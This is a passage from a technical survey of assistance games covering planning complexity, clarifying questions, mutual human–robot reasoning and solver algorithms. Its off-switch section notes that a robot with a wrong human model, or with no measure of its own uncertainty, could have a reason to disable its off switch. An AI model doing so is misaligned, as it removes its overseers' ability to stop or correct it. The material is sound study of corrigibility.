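The robot's problem can be hard even when the human's policy is fixed. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has only one possible outcome. POMDPs in general are also PSPACE-complete, but other POMDPs with this restriction are only NP-complete. The proof uses a puzzle with a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables. The human secretly picks one condition as her goal. She and the assistant take turns setting variables, and she sets hers at random. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if her condition holds at the end. It can be certain of the reward only if it can make every condition hold whatever she does, and deciding whether that is possible is PSPACE-complete.

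Her actions in this puzzle reveal nothing about her goal until it is too late, which is unusual for someone who wants help. Fern and colleagues also studied a more favorable setting. Before each of the human's steps, the assistant offers help with one action, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. If the action suits her goal, she accepts and the team earns a reward of 1. If it doesn't, she ignores the offer and loses nothing. An assistant that knew her goal would never have an offer declined, so the regret, which is the reward lost through not knowing the goal, equals the number of declined offers.

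Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple one does nearly as well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything it has seen so far, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each time the human declines an offer, the assistant can rule out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered action suited at least half, her refusal rules out the goals it suited. If it suited less than half, the action she takes instead also suits less than half, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable one, and her choice rules out all the goals that her action doesn't suit.

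With 1,024 equally likely goals, the user can decline at most ten offers, however long the task. When some goals are more common than others, the average number of declined offers is at most the entropy of the prior. For example, if half of a user's visits are to one folder and the rest are spread evenly over 512 others, the user declines at most 5.5 offers on average. No assistant can do much better in every task, because in some tasks with $n$ goals every assistant has an average regret of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$, which is five for 1,024 goals.

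These bounds apply to one task with a fixed goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study regret over many rounds with changing preferences, and prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if those preferences change in response to earlier play.

Fern and colleagues also tested assistants based on QMDP. In one game, 12 graduate students fetched wood, food or gold from a grid of 49 squares with a door on every side of each square. The assistant could open one door before each move. Two versions of the assistant cut the number of actions by 55% and 51%, compared with the fewest a player could manage alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In simulations, looking three steps ahead before using the QMDP-style estimate raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but increased the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6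 seconds. The failure to value information did little harm here, because every move the players made showed where they were going.

### Deferring to the human

The same reasoning about information can give a robot a reason to let a person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that could take an action worth $U$ to the human, where only she knows $U$. The robot has three choices. It can act at once, which has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[U]$. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and let her decide. If she is rational, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative, so the third choice is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. And

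$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose a cleaning robot wants to throw away a pile of papers. It is 90% sure that throwing them away is worth 1 point to the owner, but there is a 10% chance that she needs them, which would make it worth −5. Throwing them away immediately has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while asking her first has an expected value of 0.9, so the robot asks even though it is confident that she doesn't need them.

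The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If its belief about $U$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, deferring beats the next best choice by 0.40σ. If the mean is instead one standard deviation above zero, the advantage is only 0.08σ, and if the robot is certain of $U$, there is no advantage.

For deferring to help, the human's decision must also carry information about $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, letting the robot proceed with probability $p$, deferring would be worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

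People are somewhere between these extremes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows the action with the Boltzmann probability $1/(1+e^{-βU})$. With β = 1, the owner of the papers would approve a useful clean-up 73% of the time and a harmful one less than 1% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.65, still more than 0.4. With β = 0.2, she approves 55% of useful clean-ups and 27% of harmful ones. Deferring is then worth only 0.36, so the robot throws the papers away without asking. Deferring is the best choice only if her β is above about 0.26. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But because the robot uses its model of the person to decide whether to defer, it can't be relied on to defer when it should if that model is wrong.

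*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to the case where the human first communicates her preferences and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate her utilities from them. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those utilities. A system that outputs a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty could therefore have a reason to disable the switch.

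### Language-model assistants that ask

Assistants built on large language models face the same choice between asking and acting when a request is ambiguous. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that applies the assistance POMDP to conversations. REVOIR's fixed model of the user is a language model that answers as someone with a given intention would.

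The possible intentions are sentences, and there are far too many to list, so in the question-answering experiments a language model proposes five that fit the conversation so far and scores how well each fits. These scores serve as the belief. REVOIR then generates five questions, simulates an answer to each under every intention, updates the belief, and estimates how good its final reply would be. The value of asking a question is the average of its estimates minus a penalty for taking the user's time. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than the value of replying now.

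The first test used ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, REVOIR's answers scored up to 0.55 out of 1, with an average of 5.6 questions per conversation. A variant that chose questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answers would improve its reply, asked up to nine questions and never reached 0.54. Like the robot that started at 0.6 in the block game, it spent effort on information that would not change its actions.

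In a second version of the test, the user could correct a wrong answer. Replying early then became more useful, because a correction reveals what the user meant. REVOIR exploited this and needed only two to four questions and corrections in total. The uncertainty-reducing variant's best result was slightly better (0.58 against 0.57), but it took 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. Language models that simply reasoned in text before deciding whether to ask did not make better decisions with more reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning settings above "low".

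The second test was a simulated household in which the assistant cooked for people with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users in the examples and 56% for new users. A model trained specifically to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR did better even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. Shah and colleagues advise against separating learning from acting in this way.

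REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. More answers could not hurt an ideal planner if asking carried no penalty, so that assistant probably did not make full use of the answers. REVOIR plans only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only with a follow-up. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users, who may answer less helpfully than simulated ones.

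## When human and robot reason about each other

A robot that plays a best response treats the human's policy as fixed, but a person who knows the robot learns from her may want to change that policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game in which paperclips are worth θ each and staples are worth 1 − θ each. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

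An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below one half and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly one half. If a robot expects this behavior and sees two staples, it makes 90 more, since θ is then 1/4 on average. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

Suppose the human knows how the robot will respond. She is then really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. The mixed option is worth 51 whatever θ is, because a paperclip and a staple are together worth 1. The staples are worth 92(1 − θ), so these two options are equally good when

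$$92(1-θ) = 51, \qquad θ = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

By symmetry, 92 paperclips are worth more than the mixed option when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between the two thresholds, she should make one of each. If θ is 0.49, for example, this choice lowers the value of her own two items by 0.02 points but raises the value of the robot's items from 45.9 to 50.

Averaged over all θ, the expert's policy earns 69 and the new policy about 69.27. The gain is small because only a narrow band of preferences benefits, but it shows that expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects it. A robot that knew θ from the start could raise the average only to 69.28, so the new policy recovers nearly all of the loss caused by the robot's uncertainty about θ.

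The robot has no reason to change its replies once it learns of her new policy. If she makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, and its best reply is still to make 90 more. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried teaching in a navigation task. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid, and the robot then has to collect reward by itself from a random square. An expert drives to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is and little else. A teaching human instead chooses the path τ that maximises

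$$φ(τ)^{\top}θ - η\,\lVert φ_θ - φ(τ) \rVert^2$$

Here $φ(τ)$ measures how much of each feature the path contains, so the first term is the path's reward. The vector $φ_θ$ is what the robot would expect to see from someone with preference θ, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to match it. In one example with two good areas, her path visits both. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after seeing paths chosen this way than after seeing expert demonstrations.

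The human's lessons worked best when the robot assumed she was moderately rational. A robot learns nothing from any path if it expects random behaviour. If it expects perfect behaviour, it predicts the same path for many preferences, so she cannot show which one is hers.

### Teachers and learners

In the paperclip game, the mutual adjustment stops after one round. In general, it could continue: she adapts to the robot, the robot adapts to her new policy, and so on. Cognitive scientists had already studied this problem in teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, consider a teacher who knows the right hypothesis $h$ and chooses an example $d$ for a learner. Two equations describe them:

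$$P_T(d \mid h) \propto P_L(h \mid d)^{α}, \qquad P_L(h \mid d) \propto P_T(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe $h$, and α sets how strongly. The learner applies Bayes' rule with the teacher's probabilities. Each equation depends on the other's solution, so a solution to both is a pair of rules that reproduce each other, called a fixed point. One way to find a fixed point is to start from a guess and apply the two equations in turn until neither rule changes.

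As a simple example, suppose the human in the block game cares only about what the robot believes. The two goals are equally likely, α is 1, and the reasoning starts from a fully rational literal human, who always puts her block at the side under A and does so half the time under B. A side block then gives the learner a belief of 1/3 in B, and a top block gives it a belief of 1. A teacher who wants B therefore chooses the side with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 1/4. This probability falls to 1/6, then 1/8, and so on towards zero in later rounds, while a teacher who wants A still always chooses the side, so in the limit a side block means A and a top block means B.

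*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this alternation is a known procedure called Sinkhorn scaling, which rescales the rows and columns of a table in turn until both have the right totals. A teacher and a learner who start from the same priors and the same table will reach the same pair of rules without discussing them. If their starting points differ slightly, their rules will differ only slightly. This is reassuring because no two people share exactly the same assumptions. But Wang and colleagues warn that models which stop after one or two rounds are often far from the optimum and much more sensitive to errors about the other party.

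People seem to be good at this kind of reasoning. In one experiment by Shafto and Goodman's team, 18 students chose pairs of points to teach someone the position of a rectangle on a board. A computer marked each point as inside or outside. After correction for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge, as the model predicts. Other students, who believed a teacher had chosen the points they saw, tended to draw rectangles with the inside points in the corners.

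### The Bellman equation for mutual reasoning

Fisac and colleagues applied this model of teaching to assistance games but changed the human's aim to the team's reward. The robot's belief now matters to her only because a better-informed robot earns more reward. The robot moves first at each step. Four equations define the solution.

The first gives her policy. She follows the Boltzmann formula, using the value of the joint action for her own θ:

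$$π^H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;θ) \propto \exp\big(β\,Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;θ)\big)$$

This $Q$ includes the team's future rewards, so an action that teaches the robot something useful gets a higher value. The formula also assumes that the human knows the robot's belief $b$. Real people can only estimate $b$ from the robot's behaviour, and Fisac and colleagues treat errors in that estimate as part of the noise in the human's choices.

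The second equation is Bayes' rule with this policy as the likelihood:

$$b'(θ) \propto π^H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;θ)\, b(θ)$$

The robot, unlike the human, chooses without noise. It takes the action with the highest expected value, averaged over her possible preferences and her possible responses:

$$π^R(s,b) = \arg\max_{a^R} \sum_{θ} b(θ) \sum_{a^H} π^H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;θ)\, Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;θ)$$

The last equation is the Bellman equation, which uses all three:

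$$Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;θ) = r(s,a^H,a^R;θ) + γ\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s',b',a'^H,π^R(s',b');θ)\,\big]$$

The expectation is over the next state $s'$ and her next action $a'^H$, which she again chooses by the first equation. The second equation gives the new belief $b'$, and the third gives the robot's next action.

The result looks like a POMDP, but its belief update depends on $Q$, the quantity that the planner is trying to compute. In an ordinary POMDP, the observation probabilities are part of the problem's definition, so the planner can work out the belief after any observation before it knows any values. This is also true of an assistance POMDP, where the human's policy is fixed. Here the probabilities depend on $Q$, so to know how far a human action should shift the robot's belief, we need to know how good that action is for people with each preference. That depends on how the robot will respond,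 and the response depends on how far the action shifts its belief.

The usual backward calculation still works, but each step before the last has an extra problem. At the last step, nothing follows, so $Q$ is just the reward and her probabilities come from the first equation. One step earlier, the planner has already computed the value of every next state for every belief, but not which belief each of her actions will produce. It must therefore find action probabilities and new beliefs that are consistent with each other, and this requirement replaces the infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. The solution is a fixed point like the one between teacher and learner, and once the planner has found it, it can move back another step.

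The coordinator also avoids the hierarchy, but only if the human is perfectly rational and has agreed on a plan in advance. Fisac and colleagues allow her to make mistakes, though both players still need to know the prior and β. Malik and colleagues later found a faster method that starts from the robot's possible plans, which specify the robot's response to each human action before the method calculates her values.

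### More than one fixed point

The block game illustrates such a fixed point and shows why there may be several. The human cares about reward again, with β = 1, and the robot's belief in A starts at 0.3. The robot always responds at the side to a top block, so only its response to a side block is undetermined.

Suppose the robot responds at the side. Then a side block earns 2 and a top block 0 under A, and the reverse under B. She therefore chooses the side with probability 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B. With these probabilities, a side block raises the robot's belief in A from 0.3 to 0.76, so responding at the side is its best choice, as assumed. The team earns 1.76 on average under either goal.

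Now suppose the robot responds to a side block by placing its own on top. The human then earns 0 under A and 2 under B wherever she puts her block, so she chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. Its belief in A stays at 0.3, and responding on top is its best choice. These strategies are consistent too, but the team earns only 1.4 on average. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because people with different goals behave alike.

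At β = 1, both fixed points exist when the starting belief in A is between about 0.12 and 0.5. The first is better throughout this range, but once a pair has settled on the second, neither player can improve the result by changing strategy alone. Below 0.12, only the second exists, because people who want B are so common that most side blocks would be mistakes by them, even if everyone tried to signal.

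Sometimes the fixed points are equally good, like the coordinator's two plans for the kitchen, so comparing their values doesn't help either. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask the robot for a red or a blue object. The equations allow the red button to mean the red object, which seems natural, but they also allow it to mean the blue one. If the human thinks the robot will interpret red as blue, she should press red when she wants the blue object, and the robot should then bring the blue one.

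People often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate beforehand, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to account for focal points, but they don't include them in their equations and leave the choice between fixed points as an open problem.

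Shafto and colleagues partly answer this by starting from how someone would choose examples without trying to teach. Repeatedly applying their two equations from a given starting point leads to a single solution. In the button example, this would work if people who weren't thinking about the robot were slightly more likely to press the button that matched the object they wanted. But what stands out depends on the person and the situation, so the robot's designers and its users may have different starting points.

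### Cooking with a partner who takes hints

Fisac and colleagues tested their equations in ChefWorld, their simulated kitchen. The ingredients are spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast but no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast.

In one scenario, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic robot treats the wait as evidence that she wants soup, because a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it never works out that she wants soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

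A larger test had four recipes, all equally likely at the start. The table shows how often a literal human and robot made the right meal, and how often a pair who reason about each other did.

| Human's rationality | Literal pair | Mutual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, her actions are so noisy that neither approach does much better than guessing among the four recipes. Mutual reasoning helps more as she becomes more consistent. At β = 2.5, the mutual pair does about as well as a literal pair with a perfectly rational human. Even that literal pair fails 29% of the time, because the same action is often best for several recipes.

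In the kitchen game of Malik and colleagues, the human also signals by waiting. In their solution, the robot first prepares meat while the human prepares a tomato if she wants soup or does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would slow down a person cooking alone, but here she loses no time because the sandwich still needs two units of bread, and the two cooks can add both on the next step. With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, pairs that reasoned about each other always made the right meal, while pairs that didn't failed up to half the time.

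The humans in both kitchens were simulated, and they reasoned exactly as the robot assumed. The benefit would be smaller with a person who does not teach. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary, and found some signs that real people do teach robots through their actions.

There is better evidence that people can interpret hints from a machine. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested a system that sends people alerts during a simulated, time-critical task. The system models what its user knows and leaves out what she should be able to infer. People worked out what these incomplete alerts meant, and they preferred this system. Here the machine sends the signals and the human interprets them, so the result does not show that people would choose their own actions as signals to a robot.

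### When one round is enough

Solving for a fixed point at every step is slow, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac looked for games in which the players can stop reasoning about each other after one round. They define four players, each of whom responds to the one before:

1. The literal human works towards her goal as if she were alone.
2. The literal robot interprets her actions on that assumption, then chooses a reply by the Boltzmann formula, with its own rationality coefficient $β^R$.
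3. The pedagogic human predicts what the literal robot would do after each of her actions, and chooses accordingly.
4. The pragmatic robot expects a pedagogic human, updates its belief on that basis and gives the best reply.

Only the pragmatic robot actually acts in the world. It simulates the other three to work out what the human's action means. The value of an action to the pedagogic human is

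$$Q^{\text{ped}}(s,b,a^H;θ) = \sum_{a^R} π^{\text{lit}}(a^R \mid s,b,a^H)\, Q^O(s,a^H,a^R;θ)$$

where $π^{\text{lit}}$ is the literal robot's policy and $Q^O$ is the oracle value of a joint action. As in QMDP, this assumes that the robot will know θ from the next step onwards, which is correct if the human's action really does reveal her goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round is enough if the game meets two conditions at the current state and belief. First, no action may be among the pedagogic human's best actions for more than one goal. Second, each of her best actions, followed by the best reply, must achieve the full oracle value, so that signalling loses no value. They call such a game action-separable.

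The proof is short. If the human always takes one of her best actions, the first condition lets the pragmatic robot identify her goal with certainty from a single action. Under the second condition, revealing her goal this way loses no reward, so the two can earn the oracle value from then on. No pair of policies can exceed the oracle value, so theirs is optimal. Since they share a reward, neither could do better by changing policy alone, so the pair is also an equilibrium and no further rounds are needed.

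### One round in the block game

Suppose the robot's belief in A starts at 0.2 and $β^R$ is 1. The literal robot assumes a fully rational literal human, so a side block raises its belief in A to 1/3, the ceiling for that starting belief. A reply at the side then has an expected value of 0.67 and a reply on top 1.33. By the Boltzmann formula, it replies at the side with probability 0.34. After a top block, it is certain of B and replies at the side with probability 0.88. This gives the pedagogic human the following values:

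| Her goal | Value of a side block | Value of a top block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Her best action is the side under A and the top under B, so the first condition holds. The pragmatic robot replies at the side to either block, and the team earns 2 under either goal. This equals the oracle value, so the second condition holds too.

The same is true for every starting belief strictly between 0 and 1. Under A, a side block is always better, because a top block is wrong and the literal robot's reply can only make the outcome worse or leave the total at 0. Under B, the literal robot is certain of the goal after a top block but not after a side block, so it is less likely to reply wrongly after a top block.

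The best response to a literal human earned only 1.6 at a belief of 0.2. The improvement most helps a human who wants A when the robot initially considers A unlikely, because she can now get her shape. The players reach the same policies the coordinator chose, and they do so without agreeing on anything beforehand, as long as both reason through the same four steps.

### Why the literal robot has to be slightly noisy

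The argument would fail at a belief of 0.2 if the imagined literal robot always gave its best reply. The robot would put its block on top if the human put hers at the side, and at the side if she put hers on top. She would then get 0 under A and 2 under B wherever she put her block, so she would have no reason to signal. The same tie kept the worse of the two fixed points in place.

A little noise in the imagined robot's replies breaks the tie. That robot occasionally answers a side block with another side block, which makes placing a side block slightly better for a human who wants A and slightly worse for one who wants B. A fully rational human will act on any difference, however small, and the pragmatic robot accounts for this. The pragmatic robot's own replies contain no noise.

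A less than fully rational human needs a larger difference in value to choose reliably. With $β^R$ = 1, a side block is better by 0.92 under A and a top block is better by 0.44 under B, so a human with β of about 7 would choose correctly at least 95% of the time. With $β^R$ = 10, both differences shrink to about 0.0025, and she would need a β of over 1,000 to be equally reliable. But if the literal robot replied almost at random, her choice would hardly affect its reply, and someone who wanted B would have almost no reason to prefer a top block.

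The assumption of full rationality also explains why one round is enough here, while the teacher with α = 1 needed many. That teacher chose examples in proportion to how well they worked, so after one round she still chose the side under B a quarter of the time. The pedagogic human always takes the better action, even if it is only slightly better. This makes the calculation fast but may also make it fragile. Wang and colleagues found that communication can become unstable when teachers choose their examples too greedily.

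### The algorithm and its limits

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn the theorem into an algorithm called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response. It calculates the literal robot's belief and noisy reply for each human action, then uses these to find the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal. If one of these actions is already listed for another goal, or cannot achieve the oracle value, the algorithm reports that the game is not action-separable. Otherwise, it returns a table of which actions signal which goal. The robot looks up the human's action in the table and acts as if it had known the goal all along.

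The algorithm needs the oracle values, which come from solving one ordinary MDP for each goal. After that, the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of joint actions. The planner avoids the search over future beliefs that makes POMDPs hard.

However, this class of games is narrow. Every goal needs at least one action of its own, so the human must have at least as many actions as there are possible goals. Adding a third shape to the block game would break this condition, because the human would still have only two placements. In the Minecraft task, there are far more possible houses than actions, so one action could not identify the house.

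Even the block-building task is not action-separable at the start, because the human's first block reveals nothing about her goal. The conditions hold only once two blocks are standing, and the algorithm must check them separately for each state and belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac demonstrate the algorithm only on this task, with calculated rather than real human behaviour.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The paperclip game meets neither, because the human has infinitely many possible preferences but only three actions, and signalling at θ = 0.49 loses her 0.02 points. One round of best responses still reached the optimal equilibrium. In other games, one round may fall short of the optimum, and no general test is known for identifying those games. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the more common case in which an action narrows down the goals without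 identifying one, so the human needs several steps to convey her goal.

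## Algorithms that compute the value function

Most assistance games are not action-separable, so a planner has to search over several steps. The coordinator's POMDP is exact, but it has too many actions to search. At every step, the coordinator picks one of the human's possible rules and one robot action, which gives $|A^H|^{|Θ|} \cdot |A^R|$ choices. If the human and the robot have three actions each, there are 27 choices for two recipes and 2,187 for six.

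Malik and colleagues' method searches over plans for the robot instead of over the human's decision rules, and it still finds an optimal solution.

### Plans and their values

A conditional plan σ consists of a first action $a^R$ and, for each action $a^H$ the human might take, a further plan $v(a^H)$. It specifies in advance how the robot will respond to anything the human does, without reference to the robot's belief.

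If the human follows a fixed policy π, the entries of the plan's α-vector, one for each state and preference, are

$$α_σ(s,θ) = \sum_{a^H} π(a^H \mid s,θ)\Big[ r(s,a^H,a^R;θ) + γ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\, α_{v(a^H)}(s',θ) \Big]$$

The robot picks the plan with the highest average value under its belief.

Value iteration builds these plans backwards from the last step. It forms each longer plan by choosing a first action and assigning one of the existing plans for the remaining steps to each human action. From $n$ plans, this produces $|A^R| \cdot n^{|A^H|}$ longer ones. The algorithm then prunes every plan that is not the best at any belief. In the coordinator's problem, an action also includes the human's rule, so with six recipes and three actions each for the human and the robot, a single step produces $2187\,n^3$ plans instead of $3\,n^3$.

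### Moving the maximum inside the sum

Suppose the robot has fixed its plan σ and the human knows it. The coordinator then only has to find the best rule δ to go with the plan:

$$\max_{δ} \sum_{θ} b(θ)\Big[ r(s,δ(θ),a^R;θ) + γ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,δ(θ),a^R)\, α_{v(δ(θ))}(s',θ) \Big]$$

Each term of the sum depends on only one part of the rule, the action $δ(θ)$ for that preference. This was not true of the coordinator's original equation. There, the future value depended on the robot's new belief, which depended on what the human would have done under every other preference. With a fixed plan, the robot's next move depends only on what she actually did. The coordinator can therefore choose the best action for each preference separately, and the maximum moves inside the sum:

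$$α_σ(s,θ) = \max_{a^H}\Big[ r(s,a^H,a^R;θ) + γ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\, α_{v(a^H)}(s',θ) \Big]$$

With six recipes and three human actions, this modified Bellman update compares 18 values for each plan and state, whereas the coordinator had 729 rules to choose from. The search now covers only the robot's own $|A^R|$ actions. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal and that the update reduces the time and memory needed for each step of value iteration by a factor of about $|A^H|^{|Θ|}$.

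In the block game, the human moves first, so a plan is a reply to each of her two placements, and there are four plans. The last two columns are for a human who makes mistakes.

| Reply to side | Reply to top | Value under A | Value under B | Under A, β = 1 | Under B, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| side | top | 2 | 0 | 1.93 | 0 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
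| top | top | 0 | 2 | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If the robot always replies at the side, a rational human's best placements signal her goal, even though no one searched through signalling rules. This plan is at least as good as the others at every belief.

### A human who makes mistakes

The same idea works for a noisy human. Write $Q_σ(s,a^H;θ)$ for the expression in square brackets. It is the value of her action given the robot's plan. The update then replaces the maximum with an average over what she might do:

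$$α_σ(s,θ) = \sum_{a^H} π\big(a^H \mid Q_σ(s,\cdot\,;θ)\big)\, Q_σ(s,a^H;θ)$$

The table uses the Boltzmann formula for these probabilities.

With β = 1, the best plan depends on the robot's starting belief in A. Below 0.12, the robot should complete shape B whatever the human does. Between 0.12 and 0.91, it should always reply at the side. At a belief of 0.3, these two plans are the game's two fixed points. A search over plans picks the better one because it compares them directly.

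Above a belief of 0.91, the best plan is for the robot to reply at the side to a side block and on top to a top block, even though a reply on top is two points worse under both goals. At a belief of 0.95, this plan earns 1.83, compared with 1.76 for always replying at the side. The plan works as a threat because, if the human wants A and misplaces her block, the team now ends up with −2 instead of 0. A Boltzmann human makes mistakes less often when they lose more points, so her error rate under A falls from 12% to 2%.

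But if she puts her block on top anyway, the robot has no reason to carry out the threat, and if it replans at this point, it will reply at the side. If she expects this, the threat has no effect and the team is back to 1.76. So with a noisy human, a plan that is best in advance may not stay best.

If the human is perfectly rational, the robot's policy in the best pair is a best reply to hers in every situation the pair reaches. If the robot had a better reply to one of her actions, switching to it while her policy stayed the same would raise the total reward. If she then adjusted her policy too, the total could only rise further, so the original pair could not have been the best. This argument fails for a noisy human because a better reply to a mistake makes the mistake less harmful, and she therefore makes it more often.

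Fisac and colleagues' equations have the robot choose its best action at every belief, which rules out such threats. The two methods can therefore give different values for the same game. Pruning also becomes less safe, because a reply on top to a top block is never best at any belief. A planner that prunes separately for each arrangement of blocks would discard that reply, and with it the plan worth 1.83. Malik and colleagues' proof of optimality covers only the version with the maximum. Few people would want a household robot that makes their slips worse to discourage them, so a robot that replans at each step may be preferable even though it scores slightly lower.

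### How much faster it was

The 2018 experiments used the kitchen game. With two ingredients and the option to wait, each player has three actions. The table shows how long each method took to find the best policy.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard value iteration | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
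| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The computer had 16 GB of memory, and a newer one would shift the numbers but not the pattern.

Extra ingredients were harder for both methods than extra recipes. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish in two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. This is because the number of human actions is the exponent in the formula $|A^R| \cdot n^{|A^H|}$. If the human and the robot have three actions each and no plans are pruned, there are 3 plans for one step, 81 for two and about 1.6 million for three. With four actions each, there are 4, 1,024 and more than four trillion.

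### Approximate solvers

For larger games, Malik and colleagues put the modified update into two standard POMDP algorithms. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) keeps a limited set of beliefs and stores only the best plan for each. It adds new beliefs by simulating play and seeing where it leads. The adapted version works out the human's Q-values from the stored α-vectors at each step. Its error is at most

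$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,ε}{(1-γ)^2}$$

where ε is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest stored one. This guarantee is weak. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 100ε. In a kitchen where the total reward is never more than 1, the stored beliefs must be less than 0.01 apart from any reachable belief before the bound rules anything out.

The algorithm did much better than the bound suggests. Given an hour, standard PBVI and the adapted version both found the best possible value, 0.9025, with three or four ingredients. With five, standard PBVI found only a plan worth 0. The adapted version still reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients.

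The other algorithm, POMCP, is a tree search that estimates values by simulated play. Each simulation draws a preference from the robot's belief and plays forward from the current situation. For the robot, the search picks actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. In the adapted version, every point in the tree also stores the average result of each human action under each preference. The simulated human chooses by these averages, so she starts out almost random and improves as the search goes on. With enough exploration, the estimates converge to the true values.

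With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the adapted search earned 0.63 on average, compared with 0.43 for standard POMCP and 0.51 for a version designed for teams whose members see each other's actions. Results varied a lot between runs. With six or seven ingredients, only the adapted search solved the game within 30,000 simulations. One of the kitchens it handled had about $10^{10}$ states.

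In a second test, a scientist steers a Mars rover for part of the day, and the rover runs by itself for the rest. Only the scientist knows which types of rock are valuable. The two other searches ran out of memory as soon as the rover could take more than one step per turn.

All these solvers store or sample values for each preference separately, which is feasible for six recipes but not for the $10^{400}$ possible houses in Minecraft.

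### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues simplified the problem by fixing the human's policy in advance, which leaves the robot with an assistance POMDP. They first tried PPO, which plays many games and makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learns to build a house it can see, but it was almost useless as an assistant that had to guess the house.

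The table shows results over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The simulated human was a model that imitates recorded players. Each PPO row after the first includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
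| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

They attribute this to a reward that was too noisy to learn from. The assistant shares the human's reward, so her actions also change its score. It is also unsure of the goal, so even a sensible action sometimes loses a point. A game can last 1,500 steps, which makes it hard to tell which action helped.

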